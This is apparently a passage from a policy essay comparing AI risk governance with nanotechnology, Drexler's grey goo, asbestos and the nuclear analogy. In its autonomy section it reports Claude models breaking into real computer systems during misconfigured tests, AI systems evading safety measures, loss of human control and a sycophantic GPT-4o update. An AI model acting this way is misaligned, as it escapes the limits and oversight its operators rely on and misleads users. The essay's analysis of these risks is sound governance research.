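AI models can also gain abilities after release. Users quickly adapted GPT-4 to browse the web, carry out chemistry experiments and operate other software, including other AI models. Nanomaterials change too, for example when a coating wears off, but new software does not give them new uses. Tests done before release are therefore less reliable for AI. However, a developer can repair or withdraw a model unless people have downloaded it, while no one can retrieve silver particles from a river or nanotubes from a lung.

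The greatest difference is that AI models can act on their own. A nanotube can do great damage in a lung, but it does not pursue a goal or look for a way around a safety measure. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues warned that advanced AI systems might do both, and that people could permanently lose control of them. The models available at the time had limited autonomy, but Claude models have since broken into real computer systems during misconfigured tests.

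Drexler's assemblers were never built, but that is no reason to expect the most extreme AI risks to disappear too. Supporters of nanotechnology could dismiss grey goo because no one knew how to build an assembler, whereas companies are deliberately building AI that can act with less supervision. That doesn't make a catastrophe likely, since a system that can act alone may still be safe or easy to stop.

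Software also spreads faster than materials. A manufacturer needs factories and shipments to expose more people to a nanomaterial, but an AI company can give all its customers a new model on the same day. A flaw could then affect all of them before outsiders have finished their tests. But fast release can reveal some problems sooner. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, whereas an asbestos-like disease might not appear for 30 years.

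That benefit applies only to harms that people notice quickly. Bengio and colleagues describe a slower danger, in which companies, governments and armed forces hand more decisions to AI because human checking is expensive and their rivals have stopped paying for it. Each decision may look safe on its own. By the time the results were clearly bad, these organisations might no longer have the staff to take the work back.

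AI's main advantage over nanotechnology is that researchers can repeat tests quickly and cheaply, so research that falls behind could catch up much faster. But even frequent tests can miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues would therefore require developers of the most powerful models to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

Regulators may also find AI harder to divide by use than nanomaterials. Bosso expected the word "nanotechnology" to fade from policy debates because a nanomaterial's use is what matters. One that kills microbes is a pesticide and one that carries a treatment to the brain is a drug, so an existing agency can deal with each. The same approach works for an AI product that reads X-rays or screens job applicants, but less well for the general model underneath, which can do both jobs and many others that its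 developer never considered.

### Choosing the precedent

Critics can object that choosing nanotechnology as the comparison decides the conclusion in advance. Someone who compares AI with asbestos will expect a delayed disaster, and someone who compares it with GM crops will worry about public hostility. Nanomaterials have caused no known epidemic, so comparing AI with them makes delaying risk research look fairly safe before anyone has examined AI itself.

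Nanotechnology researchers had the same difficulty with their own precedents. Bosso found that early papers repeatedly described GM crops as a promising technology that an ill-informed public had rejected. This made educating the public seem the obvious solution, whereas a comparison with asbestos would have suggested testing the materials. Some scholars thought the comparison with GM crops was overdone, but it continued to influence debate, especially in the European Union.

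*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the history of nuclear technology to draw lessons for AI. Critics of that comparison note that a nuclear weapon has one purpose while AI has many, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies play a large part in developing AI. Hatz argues that a precedent can still be useful despite such differences. It can supply concepts, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and show which policies are likely to fail, including those that succeeded for nuclear technology but would not work for AI.

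One of her examples is the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies obtained important information despite very strict security. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would probably be close behind, leaving little time. This lesson depends on secrets being hard to keep, not on any physical likeness between a bomb and a computer program.

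Several objections to the nuclear comparison are weaker for nanotechnology, which, like AI, has many uses, is hard to detect in products and depends heavily on private companies. But Hatz's defence covers only some uses of a precedent. The failure of the EPA's voluntary reporting programme is a useful warning for AI because companies in any industry have similar reasons to keep quiet. Forecasting how much harm AI will do requires a precedent much more like AI, because the harm depends on what the product can do and how many people it reaches.

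Researchers could reduce the bias in such a forecast by choosing their cases before looking at the outcomes. They might list every major technology that companies sold widely before its risks were understood, then count how many did serious harm. Asbestos, synthetic pesticides and nanomaterials would all be on the list. The count would still be only a rough guide to AI, because none of those products could act on its own.
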